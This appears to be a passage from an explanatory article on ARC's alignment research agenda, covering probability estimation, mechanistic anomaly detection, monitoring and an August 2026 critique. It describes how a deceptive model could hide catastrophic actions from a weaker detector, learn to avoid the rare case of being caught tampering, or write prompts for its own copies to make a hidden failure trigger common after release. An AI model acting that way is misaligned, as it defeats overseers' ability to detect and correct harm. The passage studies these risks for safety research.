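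Detection fails completely if the stronger system knows which catastrophes the weaker one has no chance of recognising. Training can make this worse. The developer wants to lower $h$, but training only rewards lowering $sh$, which a model can do by getting better at hiding what it does.

ARC also describes how probability estimates might help train the AI system that guards a diamond when developers have no examples of skilled camera tampering. Even a skilled thief might get caught one time in a trillion, so training the guard to reduce the estimated probability of *detectable* tampering might teach it to protect the cameras in general. This would work if the precautions that stop detectable tampering also stop the rest. But if the guard itself tampers with the cameras, the same training could teach it to avoid the one case in a trillion where it would be caught.

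To deal with hidden harms, ARC hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless. It calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer says that he cannot explain how it would work, that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

Christiano suggests instead asking, for each situation, how likely it is that something would look "horribly wrong" if he investigated. He expects the estimated probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, but it would not jump if the model could do so in a way that no investigation would detect. It would help to ask what a thorough investigation would find if every AI system were shut down, but Christiano says even this is far from bulletproof.

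A simpler use of a detector is to run it on every output and block whatever it flags. ARC assumes that this would take too much compute, and notes that in an emergency there may be no safe action to fall back on. A reader objected that if the detector needed little compute, monitoring would solve most of the problem, and if it reasoned at length, the estimator would have to analyse a computation much longer than the model's own. ARC's researcher replied that monitoring does not produce a model that is itself unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He admitted there was a gap between analysing one pass through a network and a long chain of reasoning, but thought it was probably not that bad, because analysing a single pass would already be very hard.

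### Whether good estimates would make AI safer

In August 2026 a mathematician moving into AI safety published a critique of ARC's agenda. The critic considered the results on random networks solid but thought their benefit to safety was still only a promise. The critic argued that the result was as much an advance in AI capabilities as in safety, because ARC had used its estimator to train a network. The capabilities gain is also hypothetical so far, since ARC's method trained the network no better than ordinary training.

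The critic's main objection was to ARC's trust in data. Much of what a deployed model reads now comes from other models, because users paste in AI-written text, search tools retrieve it, and AI agents message each other. Training has optimised those models, so ARC can no longer say that nothing has shaped the data to deceive us. The critic granted that sampling would still measure such inputs correctly, but it would not show what people want, which ARC needs to know to define good behaviour. Developers might filter out the AI-written text, but the critic doubted they could keep up.

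If one copy of a deceptive model writes prompts for another copy, the model chooses some of its own inputs. It could then make the trigger for a rare failure common after release, even if that trigger appeared in none of the testers' samples, and the developer would have no way to limit $R$.

ARC had already conceded part of this. Winer argues for learning about the data from samples, except in cases of deliberate tampering, and he calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. Christiano, writing the same month as the critic, says the hypotheses ARC learns about the data do need to hold up in new situations. He still thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Including smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the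 risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* raised a more basic concern that no fact inside a model determines whether it is serving people well. Following an instruction literally can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on who gave it and why. This is a serious problem for a plan to build a fully aligned system. It matters less for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because whether an action would destroy all life on Earth does not depend on what the user meant.
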